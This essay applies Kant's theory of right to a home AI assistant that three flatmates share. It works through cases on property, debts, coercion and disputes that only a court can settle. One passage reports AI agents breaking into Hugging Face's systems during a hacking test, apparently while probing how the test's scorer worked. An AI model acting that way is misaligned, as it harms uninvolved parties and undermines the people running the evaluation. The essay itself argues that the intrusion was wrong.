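Interpreters of Kant disagree about how much public law adds. Varden describes a "libertarian" tradition, represented by Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka, and a "liberal republican" one that follows Ernest Weinrib and Ripstein. On the libertarian view, the state mainly protects rights people already had and resolves their disputes peacefully. Liberal republicans think even perfectly reasonable people would need a public authority, because several answers can be equally reasonable and nobody may impose her own choice on the rest.

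Two of Varden's examples support the liberal republicans. Locke said that people who take natural resources should leave "enough, and as good" for others. If ten people arrive on an island with ten coconuts, each may apparently take one, but the rule doesn't determine who gets the bigger or sweeter ones. In the other example, you and I build farms on opposite sides of a river and then find gold in it. The boundary could reasonably run in several places. Some claims are still clear, since nobody doubts which farmhouse belongs to each of us.

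The three flatmates live in a country with courts, so their bicycles, bank accounts and bedrooms belong to them conclusively. The top shelf of the fridge is more like provisional property. If Ana has kept her food there since she moved in, the assistant shouldn't tell Ben to throw the food out. But Ana's habit doesn't show that she may keep the whole shelf for good, and Ben can reasonably ask for a rule about who uses it.

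### Claims on other people

People can also acquire claims on what others will do. In a contract, Kant says, I acquire the other person's promise rather than the thing she promised. If I buy a horse and leave it with the seller, the horse isn't mine until delivery. Until then, I have a claim only against the seller.

Suppose Ana sells Ben her bicycle on Monday and agrees to hand it over on Friday. On Wednesday, Ben asks the assistant to unlock it. On Kant's view, the assistant should refuse because the bicycle is Ana's until she hands it over. But in some countries, ownership can pass as soon as the parties agree on the sale, so an assistant following Kant's account would still have to look up the local law.

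Status rights concern relationships in which one person may make arrangements for another. Kant's examples include parents and children, husbands and wives, and masters and servants, though few people would now accept what he says about the last two. Varden finds the category useful for thinking about care between people who aren't equally independent. For example, a parent who manages a young child's account doesn't own the child or have a contract with her. The parent may instruct the assistant about the account, but only as the child's carer.

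### Ben and the private folder

Ana keeps a private folder on her laptop. The assistant can open the folder because she has asked it to file her bills there. Ben now asks the assistant to open the folder for him.

Ana owns the laptop under existing law. Ben's request to see its contents would be permissible only if a general law allowed any flatmate to look through another's computer whenever the assistant had access to it. Under that law, Ana's laptop would be hers only while she was holding it, which contradicts settled property law. No admissible law permits the request, so it is wrong. It would be permissible if Ana agreed, but she has given permission only for filing bills, not for showing Ben the contents.

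Ben may have a good reason, such as water coming through the kitchen ceiling when he thinks the insurance policy is in the folder. Kant considers a much more desperate case, in which a shipwrecked man pushes someone else off a plank to save his own life. No threatened punishment could deter him, because a possible death sentence is less frightening than certain drowning. A court therefore can't punish him, but his act is still wrong. In the wording of *Kant's Philosophy of Law*, an 1887 translation of the *Doctrine of Right*, there cannot be "a necessity that could make what is wrong lawful". A leak is far less serious, and the assistant can ring Ana.

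The case would be harder if Ana were unconscious and the folder contained a list of her allergies. Ben wouldn't have permission just because opening it would benefit her, even if he said she would surely agree. Many legal systems allow people to presume consent in medical emergencies. Where such a rule covers the folder, the law, rather than Ben's good intentions, permits the assistant to open it.

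AI agents have also got into the computers of people who had nothing to do with their task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

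A better purpose wouldn't have made the break-in permissible. Suppose the agents had been looking for security holes so that Hugging Face could fix them. Under a general law that let anyone enter anyone else's computers to do something useful, nobody could decide who used their own machines. Security researchers can do the same work with the owner's permission, and many companies publish standing invitations to do so.

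### A hundred hours of computing time

Suppose a university gives the three flatmates 100 hours on a fast computer but doesn't say how to divide the time. Ana asks first, for 70 hours to render an animated film. Ben then asks for 40 hours and Chen for 30, both for coursework. Together they want 140 hours.

They could divide the time in several ways:

- **First use:** each person gets what they ask for, in order, until the hours run out.
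- **Equal shares:** everyone may have a third, and anything a person doesn't want goes to the others equally.
- **Need:** required coursework comes first, and other projects get what is left.

| Law | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| Equal shares | 35 | 35 | 30 |
| Need | 30 | 40 | 30 |

All three laws treat the flatmates alike and hand out exactly 100 hours, so the principle of right doesn't choose between them.

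Asking first doesn't make these hours Ana's property. Kant gives priority to whoever takes an unowned thing first, but these hours already belong to all three people, because the university gave them the hours jointly. Kant says that when people hold land in common by agreement, none of them may take part of it for private use.

Even if the hours had belonged to nobody, it wouldn't be obvious what counts as taking them. Ana sent the first request, but Ben might have been the first to start a program. Kant requires both a sign of possession, which a request seems to be, and control, which running a program seems to be. Ripstein points out that it's clear what taking control means for an apple you are holding, but not for land. The law has to choose a definition for land, and would have to choose one for computing time too.

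Equal shares raise Varden's coconut problem, because equal amounts can differ in value. An hour the night before Ben's coursework is due is worth much more to him than an hour the following week. Even if the assistant gave everyone the same number of hours, it would still have to decide who gets the more valuable ones.

The need rule is a little surprising, because Kant gives need no weight of its own. The flatmates can still adopt a law that mentions need if it applies to them all in the same way, but they would have to define need. The coursework rule puts Ana last even if she earns her living from the film. Varden reports that liberal republican interpreters do give need a place in public law. They argue that a state must guarantee poverty relief, since otherwise a poor person could do nothing legally without some private person's permission. That is a strong argument about food and shelter,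 but it doesn't settle how to share a gift of computing time.

Until the three flatmates agree on a rule, it is undetermined whether Ana or Ben gets even one hour. An engineer might want the assistant to let them start on 30 hours each, since all three laws give them at least that much. But the flatmates could also hold a lottery for all 100 hours, and either Ana or Ben might then get nothing.

Once the users have agreed on a rule for sharing the computer, the assistant should apply it as it stands. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chen choose equal shares, and Ana then spends a weekend repairing the connection to the computer and asks for extra hours in return. *Kant's Philosophy of Law* describes a similar case, in which the partners in a company have agreed to share profits equally, but one of them has done more work and lost more money than the rest. It would be equitable to give him more, but a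 judge couldn't award it, because nothing in the contract shows how much more. The users' agreement doesn't specify how many extra hours Ana's work earns either, so the assistant should keep the shares equal. Ben and Chen can still give her some of their hours if they think she deserves them.

### Data and AI-generated work

In Kant's strict sense, only a physical thing can be property, though people often speak of owning their data. Ana can own her laptop, but she can't own the information on it in the same way. Kant's argument that usable things must be ownable also has less force for data, because any number of people could use unowned data at once. If Ben copies Ana's holiday photos, for example, she still has them.

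It would often be hard to say who owns personal data. A photo of Ana and Ben contains personal data about both, and Ana may have taken it with Chen's phone. If everyone had full control over data about themselves, Ana could insist on keeping the photo and Ben could insist on deleting it.

Ana still has some protection. Ben may not open her folder, because he would be using her laptop. If she stores the photos online, she can hold the storage company to its promise to keep them private, but that promise binds only the company. If the photos leak onto a public website and Ben looks at them there, he hasn't used her laptop or broken a contract, so Kant's theory of property gives her no complaint against him. She might appeal to innate right if he used the photos to blackmail her. Otherwise, she would need a public law, such as a data protection statute, that limits what people may do with information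 about others.

AI-generated work also raises the question of ownership. Suppose Ana has the assistant write a short story, and Ben posts it on his website. If she printed the story on her own paper, she owns the printout, but Ben didn't take the printout. Spending an evening refining her instructions doesn't make the story hers either, because Kant doesn't think labour creates ownership.

Kant thought that authors have rights in their books, but his reason doesn't fit well with a story written by an AI assistant. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, he describes a book as a speech that the author makes to the public through a publisher. A pirate publisher does wrong by speaking in the author's name without permission. In a 1785 essay, Kant allowed people to copy works of art they had lawfully acquired, because he regarded those as things and not as speech. An assistant isn't a person, so a story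 it writes isn't anybody's speech until somebody adopts it. If one user, Ana, publishes the story as her own, another user, Ben, may not reissue it in her name without her permission. It's less clear that Kant's argument would forbid Ben to post a story that Ana never published.

United States copyright law also requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), when it upheld a refusal to register an image because the applicant, Stephen Thaler, had named his software as the only author. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't currently give users enough control to make them authors. People can still have copyright in the parts they write themselves, and in the creative way they select, arrange or alter what the system produces.

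If Ana only wrote prompts, she probably has no copyright in the story under US law. The provider's terms may say that she owns the output, but that is a promise between her and the provider. To stop Ben from posting the next story, she would do better to have him promise not to.

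## Coercion and who may enforce a right

Ben's promise not to post Ana's next story protects her only if somebody may hold him to it. Kant thought this was true of rights in general, and wrote that right and the authorisation to use coercion "mean one and the same thing" (6:232). An assistant that controls three people's locks, accounts and files therefore needs to know how much coercion a right allows and who may use it.

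In March, Ana lent Ben 200 euros, and he agreed in writing to repay her by 1 June. On 10 June he still hasn't paid, and Ana tells the assistant to lock him out of the flat until he does.

### The hindrance argument

Kant's argument for coercion, at 6:231, is only a few lines long. Its steps are:

1. A wrong hinders someone's freedom under universal laws.
2. Coercion also hinders freedom.
3. Coercion that opposes a wrong therefore hinders a hindrance to freedom.
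4. Whatever does no more than hinder a hindrance to freedom is consistent with everyone's freedom under universal laws.
5. Whatever is consistent with everyone's freedom under universal laws is right.
6. So coercion that opposes a wrong is right, and anyone's right brings with it an authorisation to coerce those who infringe it.

The argument needs the words "no more than" in step 4, though they aren't Kant's. If Ben tries to take Ana's coat, she may hold on to it. If she also breaks his phone, she hinders something he was free to do, and his attempt to take the coat doesn't justify that.

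Step 4 also depends on what freedom means. On the non-interference view that Love rejects, Ana would make Ben less free by holding on to the coat, so she would only replace one loss of freedom with another. The argument works only if freedom already has limits, so that Ben was never free to take other people's coats.

Ripstein, in *Authority and Coercion*, contrasts Kant's idea of coercion with one he finds in John Stuart Mill. For Mill, to coerce people is to impose a loss on them, such as a fine, to change their behaviour. This makes coercion hard to justify, because hardly anyone thinks we may force people to do whatever they ought to do. Kant's main example is a creditor, who has a right to compel payment but not to punish non-payment. Ripstein adds the example of someone who takes your coat by honest mistake. You may take it back simply because it's yours, even if this teaches nobody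 to be more careful. This imposes no loss on the other person, who should never have had it.

### From a wrong to the use of force

The argument explains why force may oppose the violation of a right, but not why only some moral duties give other people enforceable rights. Willaschek (2025), in *Law and Morality in Kant*, accepts that coercion follows from Kant's concept of right, but denies that we can derive this concept from Kant's ethics without also assuming that people have enforceable rights. One of his examples is a friend's promise to stand by you in difficult times. She has a strict moral duty to keep it, but few people would want anyone to force her to.

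Willaschek reports Guyer's reply that breaking such a promise doesn't hinder anyone's freedom, because rational people don't rely too heavily on promises that aren't legally binding. Willaschek finds this implausible, since people build their lives around wedding vows. A broken promise can also stop someone from doing what she otherwise would have done. If Chen promises Ana a lift to the airport and doesn't turn up, Ana may miss her flight. By contrast, Philipp-Alexander Hirsch, in the same volume, thinks that even a promise to help a friend move house is enforceable, unless the friends have agreed on exceptions such as a family emergency.

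Willaschek's objection matters for the assistant whether or not he is right about Kant. The assistant has to find out from contract law whether Chen's promise is enforceable before the hindrance argument applies, so it can't use that argument to settle the question.

Hirsch's chapter, *Legal Coercion as a Moral Problem* (2025), also gives a more general argument that wrongs may be met with force. Using force on a stone raises no moral problem, so Hirsch thinks we need to explain why we may not use it on a person, whereas people usually ask why we ever may. Kant's answer is that persons are ends in themselves, and others may not treat them merely as means. But this protects a person only in conduct that is compatible with the same protection for everyone else. If Ben tries to hit Ana and she pushes his arm away, she doesn't treat him merely as a means, because hitting her was never part of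 his protected freedom, and so she needs no further permission to stop him.

This closes the gap, but it may allow too much force. Kant held that people also have strict duties to themselves, including a duty not to kill themselves, and that nobody else may enforce these duties. Hirsch argues that on Kant's premises others may physically stop a person from breaking such a duty. The person owes the duty only to himself, so nobody may order him to fulfil it under threat, but he has no right not to be stopped. Kant counts drunkenness as a breach of a duty to oneself, so by the same reasoning the assistant would be allowed to lock away Ben's whisky for his own good. Anyone who rejects this result has a reason to doubt that everybody else may always use force against a person who acts wrongly.

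Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that some coercion against Ben would be right, not that Ana may be the one to use it. In an earlier essay, which *Kant's Justification of State Authority and Its Limits* quotes, Kant says that within a state only its head may exercise rightful coercion. His account of strict right helps explain this restriction.

### Strict right as reciprocal coercion

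Strict right is right without any appeal to virtue or conscience. In John Ladd's translation, *Metaphysical Elements of Justice*, Kant's heading for it mentions "a general reciprocal use of coercion" that is consistent with everyone's freedom. On this account, Ana's right to the 200 euros means that Ben must pay whether or not he wants to or feels that he ought to, under a law that would equally make Ana pay if she were the debtor. Kant compares this reciprocal coercion to the equal and opposite forces that physical bodies exert on each other.

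Ripstein argues that coercion has to be reciprocal to be a matter of right. If I can make you respect my rights only because I am stronger, we aren't both subject to the same law. In a flat with smart locks, who is stronger depends largely on account settings. If only Ana's account controls the front door, she can lock Ben out over a debt, but he can't do the same to her.

If all three flatmates controlled the lock, they would have equal power, but each would still depend on the others' private choices. The same would be true under a law that let anyone lock out anyone else at will.

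### Why consent removes a wrong

Ripstein imagines an intruder who breaks into your home while you are out, eats a dinner he has brought with him, and cleans up before he leaves. He does you no harm, but he wrongs you by using your home for a purpose you haven't adopted. If you had invited him, his dinner would have been one of your purposes too, and he would have done nothing wrong.

Consent matters only where an act would otherwise be wrong. Ana doesn't need Ben's consent to lock her own bedroom or to get back a bicycle he has taken from her. Two people also can't agree to limit the rights of a third, so Chen's approval doesn't entitle Ana to lock Ben out of a place he has a right to enter.

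Some agreements are too doubtful to count as consent. Ripstein mentions a professor who asks graduate students to look after his house and preserve the vegetables from his garden. The work may not harm them, but students who depend on him may not feel free to refuse. The assistant should likewise be cautious about treating Ben's agreement as consent if he accepts a new house rule just after Ana has threatened to delete his account.

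### A definition an assistant could use

Ripstein thinks there are exactly three ways for one private person to wrong another's freedom. One can interfere with her body or property, fail to do what one has contracted to do for her, or make her or her property serve ends she doesn't share. He wrote about people, but we can adapt his list for an assistant. The assistant coerces someone if, without her valid consent, it does any of the following:

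- stops her from using her body, her belongings, or a place or service she has a right to use;
- uses her body or belongings for someone else's purposes;
- withholds something she has a right to receive;
- threatens to do any of these things.

Coercion in this sense can be rightful, as when a bailiff takes 200 euros from Ben under a court order. But Ana doesn't coerce Ben at all when she holds on to her own coat, because he has no right to it.

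| What the assistant does | Example | Is it coercion? |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to help | It won't ask Ana's friends to lend Ben money | No, he keeps everything he had |
| Withdraws a favour | It stops letting Ben use Ana's film subscription | No, Ana was free to stop sharing it |
| Withdraws a service he has a right to | It stops answering Ben, who pays a third of its cost | Yes |
| Threatens to end a favour | It tells him he gets no more films until he pays Ana | No |
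| Threatens a wrong | It tells him it will delete his coursework unless he pays | Yes |
| Deceives him out of his money | It invents an electricity bill and sends his payment to Ana | Yes |
| Blocks him physically or digitally | It locks him out of the flat or changes his email password | Yes |

In Ripstein's example of a favour that ends, you have an old garage next to my garden, and I grow mushrooms in its shade. If you pull the garage down, my mushrooms may die, but you haven't wronged me, because I never had a right to the shade. You may also threaten to pull it down unless I pay you. By contrast, Ben has a right to the assistant's help if he pays for a third of the assistant, but if Ana pays for all of it and merely lets him use it, she may stop letting him. The assistant therefore must know who is paying to tell whether ignoring Ben's messages would be coercion.

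Deception can combine several wrongs. In Ripstein's example, someone fraudulently sells you an unprofitable business, and you waste more money trying to save it. The seller has broken the contract, caused you to waste your resources, and used you for his own ends. Kant didn't think every lie violates a right, since people can usually decide for themselves whether to believe what they hear. An assistant that tells Ben his bad haircut looks nice is being dishonest without taking anything from him.

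The definition doesn't explain why many legal systems forbid blackmail. If Ana may tell Chen that Ben failed his exam, then she isn't threatening to do anything wrong when she says she will tell Chen unless Ben pays her 500 euros. The assistant should still follow laws against such threats.

### Locking Ben out

Ben is already coercing Ana in this sense, because he is keeping money she has a right to receive. Ripstein counts breaking a contract as coercive, though "coercion" seems a strong word for a late payment. The question is whether locking Ben out would oppose that wrong.

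Locking Ben out could get Ana her 200 euros only by making him uncomfortable enough to pay, since he can keep the money whether or not he can get into his home. It would deprive him of the use of that home, to which the lease entitles him. Three nights in a hostel at 80 euros a night would cost him 240 euros, more than he owes, and Ana would still be waiting for her money.

Hirsch distinguishes physical coercion, which restricts what a person can do, from psychological coercion, which works through fear of what will happen. He reads the argument at 6:231 as covering only physical resistance to a wrongful act. Locking Ben out involves both types of coercion, but the physical part stops him from doing something rightful. Ripstein is more willing to allow pressure and thinks people may use threats to protect rights, as long as the means could apply to everyone and interfere with freedom no more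 than necessary. Even by this standard, Ana's plan fails if she can recover the money without keeping Ben from his bed.

A different wrong could justify closing the same door. Suppose Ben picks up Ana's laptop and heads out to sell it. Ana may hold on to it or ask the assistant to disable it remotely. If that doesn't stop him, the assistant could keep the front door shut until he puts the laptop down. This would oppose the wrong as it happened and end when it did. Ana can authorise closing the door herself because there is no time to ask anyone else and she is only keeping what she already has.

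Recovering a debt is harder to justify than stopping a theft. If Ben had taken Ana's coat last week, she could point to the coat and take it back. But no particular banknotes in Ben's wallet belong to her. As with the bicycle Ben bought but hadn't yet received, she has a claim to something he must do. (Ripstein seems to allow people to take a bicycle that someone has promised them, which is hard to square with Kant's view of such sales.)

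Since Ben's bank account is connected to the assistant, Ana might ask it to transfer 200 euros to her. That would be much closer to redress than a locked door, because it would give her what he owes and nothing more. But Ben may say he has already repaid 60 euros by buying her groceries, while she thought the groceries were a present. If the assistant takes the full amount, it imposes Ana's version of events on him. A court can authorise the transfer. Until it does, the assistant can remind Ben, list the relevant messages and payments, and help Ana prepare her claim.

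Keeping Ben out for another night after he has paid, or charging him 50 euros for the annoyance, would be punishment rather than recovery, because it wouldn't restore anything Ana had lost under their agreement. Public law does use threats of punishment, and Guyer notes that such a threat is hollow unless the state carries it out. But Kant gives the right to punish to the ruler of a state, so neither Ana nor her assistant may punish Ben.

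### Enforcing a right or adding to Ana's power

Ripstein (2009) observes in *Force and Freedom* that somebody has to make a law, apply it to particular cases, and enforce it. Each of these tasks requires a choice, and the power to make that choice has to be compatible with the freedom of the people it binds. When Ana asks the assistant to lock Ben out, she makes all three choices herself. She invents a rule that debtors lose access to the flat, decides that Ben has broken his agreement, and orders the penalty. The assistant contributes only the power to carry out the penalty, which Ana would otherwise have had to enforce by physically keeping Ben out.

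Letting the assistant decide whether Ben owes the money would not solve Kant's problem, because its maker is a private party with no authority over Ben. The assistant could read the loan agreement and the bank records and give a sensible answer about whether the groceries were a present. It might well be less biased than Ana, which would be a good answer to Locke's worry that people favour themselves when they judge their own disputes. But as Ripstein notes, Kant's problem remains even when everyone judges in good faith.

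The assistant may still block one user on another's behalf. If Ben tries to open Ana's private folder, the assistant can keep it locked. Ana isn't using the assistant to control anything of Ben's, and it would protect his folder from her in the same way. In the front door example, she would be using it to control access to his home.

Prior agreement often changes the answer. Suppose all three flatmates sign a rule that if anyone is more than a week late in repaying a written loan, the assistant will transfer the amount owed from the debtor's account. When Ben's week is up, the transfer resembles a direct debit he set up himself. He helped make the rule, it binds Ana and Chen as much as him, and it leaves little room for anyone to invent a penalty.

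The three could agree that anyone who owes money loses access to a games console they own together, but an agreement to allow lockouts is more doubtful. Many legal systems don't let landlords lock tenants out without a court order, even when the tenants have signed a contract that allows it. Where the law gives Ben the same protection against his flatmates, his signature doesn't give Ana permission to lock the door, because his consent can remove a wrong only if he is able to give up the right.

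Ben may also object when the transfer is about to happen. If he only regrets signing, his objection shouldn't stop it unless banking law lets him cancel the permission. If regret were enough to stop it, the agreement would bind him only for as long as he liked it. But if he says he has already repaid part of the loan, he accepts the agreement but disputes how much he still owes. The assistant should then hold back the disputed amount unless the agreement names someone to settle the dispute.

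## Cases that only public law can settle

A court could decide whether Ben's groceries repaid part of Ana's loan, because contract law already covers loans. No existing law covers some other disputes in the flat. Last summer, Ana and Ben cycled across Portugal and together wrote a forty-page journal of the trip, including several pages about a panic attack Ana had in Porto. The only copy is in the household account, which the assistant manages. Ana now tells the assistant to delete the journal, and Ben tells it not to.

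Ana and Ben never discussed what would happen to the journal. Copyright law deals mainly with who may copy or publish a text, so suppose that no statute or court in their country has settled whether one co-author may destroy the only copy. On this question, they are in much the same position as people in Kant's state of nature, even though their country has courts.

### Three defects

In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, Ripstein argues that life without public authority has three defects: unilateral choice, lack of assurance, and indeterminate rights. None of them comes from selfishness or ignorance. Kant thought people would face these problems "no matter how good and right-loving" they were, so Ana and Ben would face them even if both were kind and sensible.

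Unilateral choice is the most general problem. If Ben announces that the journal is permanent, he is trying to impose a new duty on Ana by himself, as she did when she claimed the living room for every Friday. If Ana announces that either author may withdraw the text, she is likewise making a rule for Ben. Ripstein compares this to Hart's remark that people who make contracts and wills act as small-scale legislatures. They can do so because a legal system gives them that power, which people cannot give themselves.

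On Ripstein's account, no private person may force another to do what she would have agreed to, unless she actually agreed. So an assistant could not rightfully hold Ana and Ben to what they would have agreed to if they had thought about it in Portugal, even if most co-authors would accept "delete only if we both want to".

Lack of assurance would be a problem even if everyone knew what belonged to whom. Suppose Ana owns the pages she wrote and Ben owns his, but either can edit the whole file and nobody enforces the division. Kant holds that Ana has no obligation to leave Ben's pages alone unless she has assurance that he will leave hers alone. Ripstein thinks this point is moral, although it resembles Hobbes's worry that whoever keeps a bargain first may look foolish. If Ana holds back while Ben does as he likes, he can use her pages for his own purposes whenever he chooses. She has a duty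 to accept limits only as part of a system that limits him too.

Public enforcement provides assurance mainly by guaranteeing a remedy. A right still holds after someone violates it, so someone who misses a noon appointment should still turn up at 12:15, and someone who destroys your pen owes you a pen or its price. File permissions could also stop Ana and Ben from touching each other's pages, perhaps more reliably than a court could, but then their security would depend on whoever controls the permissions.

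Rights can also be indeterminate when people agree on a rule and the state enforces it. Suppose the law lets each author delete her own contributions. Ana drafted the pages about Porto, and Ben later rewrote almost every sentence. A further rule could assign each page to whoever wrote most of the words, but somebody would still have to decide whether a sentence that Ben only rearranged counts as his. No set of rules can classify every case in advance, so somebody has to judge, and Ana and Ben may judge differently in good faith. If Ana had to accept Ben's judgement, her rights would extend only as far as he thought they did.

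Some claims don't need a judge. Chen wrote none of the journal and has no agreement with its authors, so enjoying it doesn't entitle him to demand that they keep it. But even rights over one's own body can be unclear. Ripstein asks whether you wrong someone standing at the edge of a cliff if you startle him by shouting, without touching him.

Each defect calls for a different institution. A legislature authorises the rules, an executive enforces them, and courts apply them to particular cases. The highest court can make mistakes, but its decision is final because it has the authority to decide for everyone.

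### The duty to leave the state of nature

Kant concludes that people who can't avoid affecting one another have a duty to enter a civil condition, and that others may force them to. If they stay out of it and feud over their belongings, they do each other no wrong, but they do wrong "in the highest degree" by choosing a condition in which nobody's belongings are secure.

Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, deny that Kant proved this. They begin with provisional ownership, which is ownership that no public authority has yet confirmed, and argue that it is impossible. They rely on a distinction between claims and liberties from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. If I have a claim, somebody else has an enforceable duty to me. If I have only a liberty, I do no wrong by acting, but nobody has to let me succeed. In football, for example, both teams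 are at liberty to score, and neither has to let the other do so. The argument goes as follows:

1. Owning a thing involves a claim, so others must have a duty to leave the thing alone.
2. Kant says that in the state of nature nobody has to refrain from taking what another person possesses.
3. So a provisional owner doesn't own anything.
4. Kant says people may force others into a state in order to secure what they own.
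5. Since they don't own anything yet, this justification fails.

Martin Stone and Rafeeq Hasan defend Kant by arguing that anyone who demands respect for her own claims commits herself to a system that respects everyone's. Slenzok and Trzcionka reply that a duty to leave the state of nature must already be enforceable there, so somebody there must have a matching right. If that right came from acquiring things, it would be a conclusive property right, which Kant says people can't yet have.

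The best Kantian reply probably starts by accepting step 3 for things that nobody is holding. Ripstein comes close to this when he says a provisional owner may use force to keep a thing only while she physically possesses it, since taking it would then also interfere with her body. But the duty to enter a state can have another basis. *The Duty to Enter a Civil Condition* (Karbalaei Mahdi, 2018) derives it from the innate right to freedom. Rational agents need independence from other people's choices, they need to possess things to exercise that independence, and possession is compatible with everyone's freedom only under public laws.

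If this is right, Ana can't yet demand the journal from Ben, but she can demand a fair way of deciding what happens to it. Similarly, two people who sue each other over a painting both have a right to a hearing, though at most one has a right to the painting. So a person in the state of nature can have an enforceable right that isn't a property right.

Slenzok and Trzcionka anticipate the appeal to innate freedom and argue that states violate it too. Legislators are individuals who impose rules on everyone else and can change them at any time. Kant says that the head of state may coerce others without being subject to coercion. The philosopher Billy Christmas, whose work they develop, adds that founding a state is as unilateral as claiming a field. Without a state, people could choose their own judges, whose rulings would at first bind only the parties and would spread only as other judges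 adopted them. Slenzok and Trzcionka conclude that we have a duty to stay in the state of nature unless something outweighs it. They admit that this depends on whether conventions would really develop this way. If rival judges and enforcers went to war instead, a state might still be better.

They also admit that a convention is imposed on anyone who arrives after it has formed and would have preferred another. Their example is a driver who insists on keeping left in a country that drives on the right. They say people may punish him for breaching his duty to enter a lawful condition. That duty is very close to the one Kant was trying to establish, so they seem to disagree with him mainly about whether the lawful condition has to be a state.

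A Kantian still has to explain why a legislature's rules are any less unilateral than Ben's. In *Kantian-Republicanism*, Elijah (2025) interprets Kant as saying that the state is the people's agent, so when it makes a law, it is as if they had made it themselves. Elijah finds this attractive but rejects Kant's account of how the people authorise their agent, which relies on a kind of consent outside ordinary experience. He would replace it with popular control of the government. This makes Kant's theory more plausible but weakens the claim to authority of any state whose people can't control it.

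### Who could decide about the journal

For Kant, only an omnilateral will, which unites everyone it binds, can settle what Ana and Ben owe each other, although an engineer has several more convenient ways to decide the matter.

The provider's terms might say that anyone who can edit a shared file may delete it. Ana and Ben both accepted the terms, but each made a contract with the provider, not with the other. If Ana deletes the journal, the provider can't complain, but Ben still might. The terms could bind Ana and Ben to each other, as a chess club's rules bind its members, if they had read the terms and meant them to govern their relationship. Ripstein notes that a private association has only the powers its members transfer to it, and few people who click "accept" intend to let a software company decide what they owe their flatmates.

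Slenzok and Trzcionka prefer private law partly because no private judge could change the whole system overnight. A provider can often change all its terms overnight, which makes them a poor source of authority on Slenzok and Trzcionka's view as well as on Kant's.

The operator, here the company behind the household app, might have a policy of giving control of a file to whoever created it. If Ana opened the blank document, she could then delete all forty pages. This rule treats all users alike, but so would one that favoured the last person to edit the file. The operator would also write the rule, apply it to the journal and carry out the deletion. Kant separates these powers because officials who can change a rule to suit the case in front of them are using force without law. It would be fairer if the operator published its policy in advance and let an outside body hear appeals, but the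 policy would still be private.

The flatmates could vote. If Chen sides with Ana, Ben loses two to one, but as with his private messages, the vote binds him only if he has agreed to majority decisions. Their arrangement is voluntary, and anyone may withdraw from it. On the Kantian view, a parliamentary majority may bind people who never agreed to it because people who can't avoid one another need a common authority, and a constitution gives parliament its powers and limits them. Slenzok and Trzcionka find it mysterious that majorities and officials could have an authority that private people lack. The Kantian argument is weakest where citizens have little real control over those who govern them.

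The assistant could also make the choice itself. Wright's program can list consistent sets of rules, such as one that lets either author withdraw the journal and one that requires both to agree. Where the law leaves a real dilemma, she would let the machine choose between the sets, by a principle of justice if possible and otherwise by an ethical principle such as minimising harm. But the decision about the journal can wait, unlike one about a runaway trolley. If the assistant chose anyway, it would be imposing its maker's decision procedure on Ana and Ben, even if that procedure was a coin toss. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which might help them reach a settlement, but the prediction wouldn't bind Ben as a ruling would.

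Only a court meets Kant's requirement, and only if it belongs to a legitimate state. It doesn't need a statute about travel journals to decide the case. Ripstein argues that the legal system as a whole authorises judges to decide private disputes, so that every legal question has an authorised answer. The judge might find that neither Ana nor Ben has a legal claim, which would at least tell them that the matter is theirs to work out.

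A lawsuit could take a year and cost more than the trip to Portugal, so Ana and Ben could instead ask a friend to decide and promise to accept the result. The friend would have authority over them because they both agreed to it, and many legal systems enforce agreements of this kind. The friend couldn't decide anything for Dora, who never agreed.

### What to do in the meantime

The assistant has to do something with the journal while it waits for a decision. Neither Kant nor Wright discusses this problem for shared assistants, but Kant's argument suggests that a sensible aim is to leave the parties able to reach a rightful settlement. If the assistant deletes the journal today, a court can award Ben money next year but can't give him back the text.

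One policy is to take only reversible steps. The assistant can't restore the journal after deleting it, so this policy favours keeping it for now. But that gives Ben a reason to drag out the dispute. Keeping the journal can also lead to irreversible harm, for example if he sends the pages about Porto to Ana's employer. The assistant would therefore have to stop both Ana and Ben from copying, sharing or deleting the file.

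Another policy is to preserve the status quo, but it may be unclear what that is. Suppose the account automatically deletes any file that nobody has edited for a year, and the journal will reach that limit on Friday. Preserving the status quo could mean keeping the journal or leaving the deletion schedule unchanged. The policy also rewards people who act just before a dispute begins. If Ben removed Ana's access at noon and she complained at one, preserving the status quo as of one o'clock would leave her without access.

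The assistant could also let Ana and Ben settle the dispute, telling each what the other wants and suggesting that they remove the pages about Porto and keep the rest. This respects their equality best, because they would decide for themselves, but it doesn't determine what happens to the file until they reply. If Ben ignores the messages, the assistant can't treat a week's silence as consent unless he has accepted that rule.

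It seems best to combine these policies. The assistant should lock the journal against deletion, copying and sharing, tell both authors what it has done, and keep the lock until they agree or somebody with authority decides. The lock still imposes on both of them, since Ana has to put up with the journal's existence and Ben can't use it. But it imposes less than a final decision would, and it leaves both outcomes possible.

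This won't work for the living room on Friday night, because the date is fixed. If the assistant locked the room until the flatmates agreed, Ben would get the quiet he wanted. The assistant should raise the conflict as early as it can. If Ana and Ben still disagree when the party is due to start, it should leave the room open and decline to enforce either person's claim.

### When two countries disagree

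Suppose Ana moves to a country whose law lets people have writing about their health erased, while Ben stays in one whose law entitles each co-author to keep a copy. Both laws are legitimate, but neither country's legislature represents both Ana and Ben.

Kant thought that states are in a state of nature with one another. Slenzok and Trzcionka point out that citizens of different states already deal with each other without a common government, and they take this as a case of people managing under anarchy. A Kantian would reply that these dealings suffer from the defects Ripstein describes, and that they go as well as they do partly because national courts enforce contracts.

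The assistant should first check whether it can obey both laws, perhaps by giving Ben a copy without the pages about Porto. If it can't, it should consult the rules that most countries have for deciding which country's law governs a cross-border dispute. The conflict remains only if each country's rules select its own law. In that case, the assistant should keep the file locked and refer Ana and Ben to people who can advise them.

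A provider may find it cheaper to apply the strictest country's law everywhere, and it is free to offer a more limited product. But it can't claim public authority for a rule about what Ben owes Ana if the only legislature that passed the rule has no authority over Ben.

### Law-following AI

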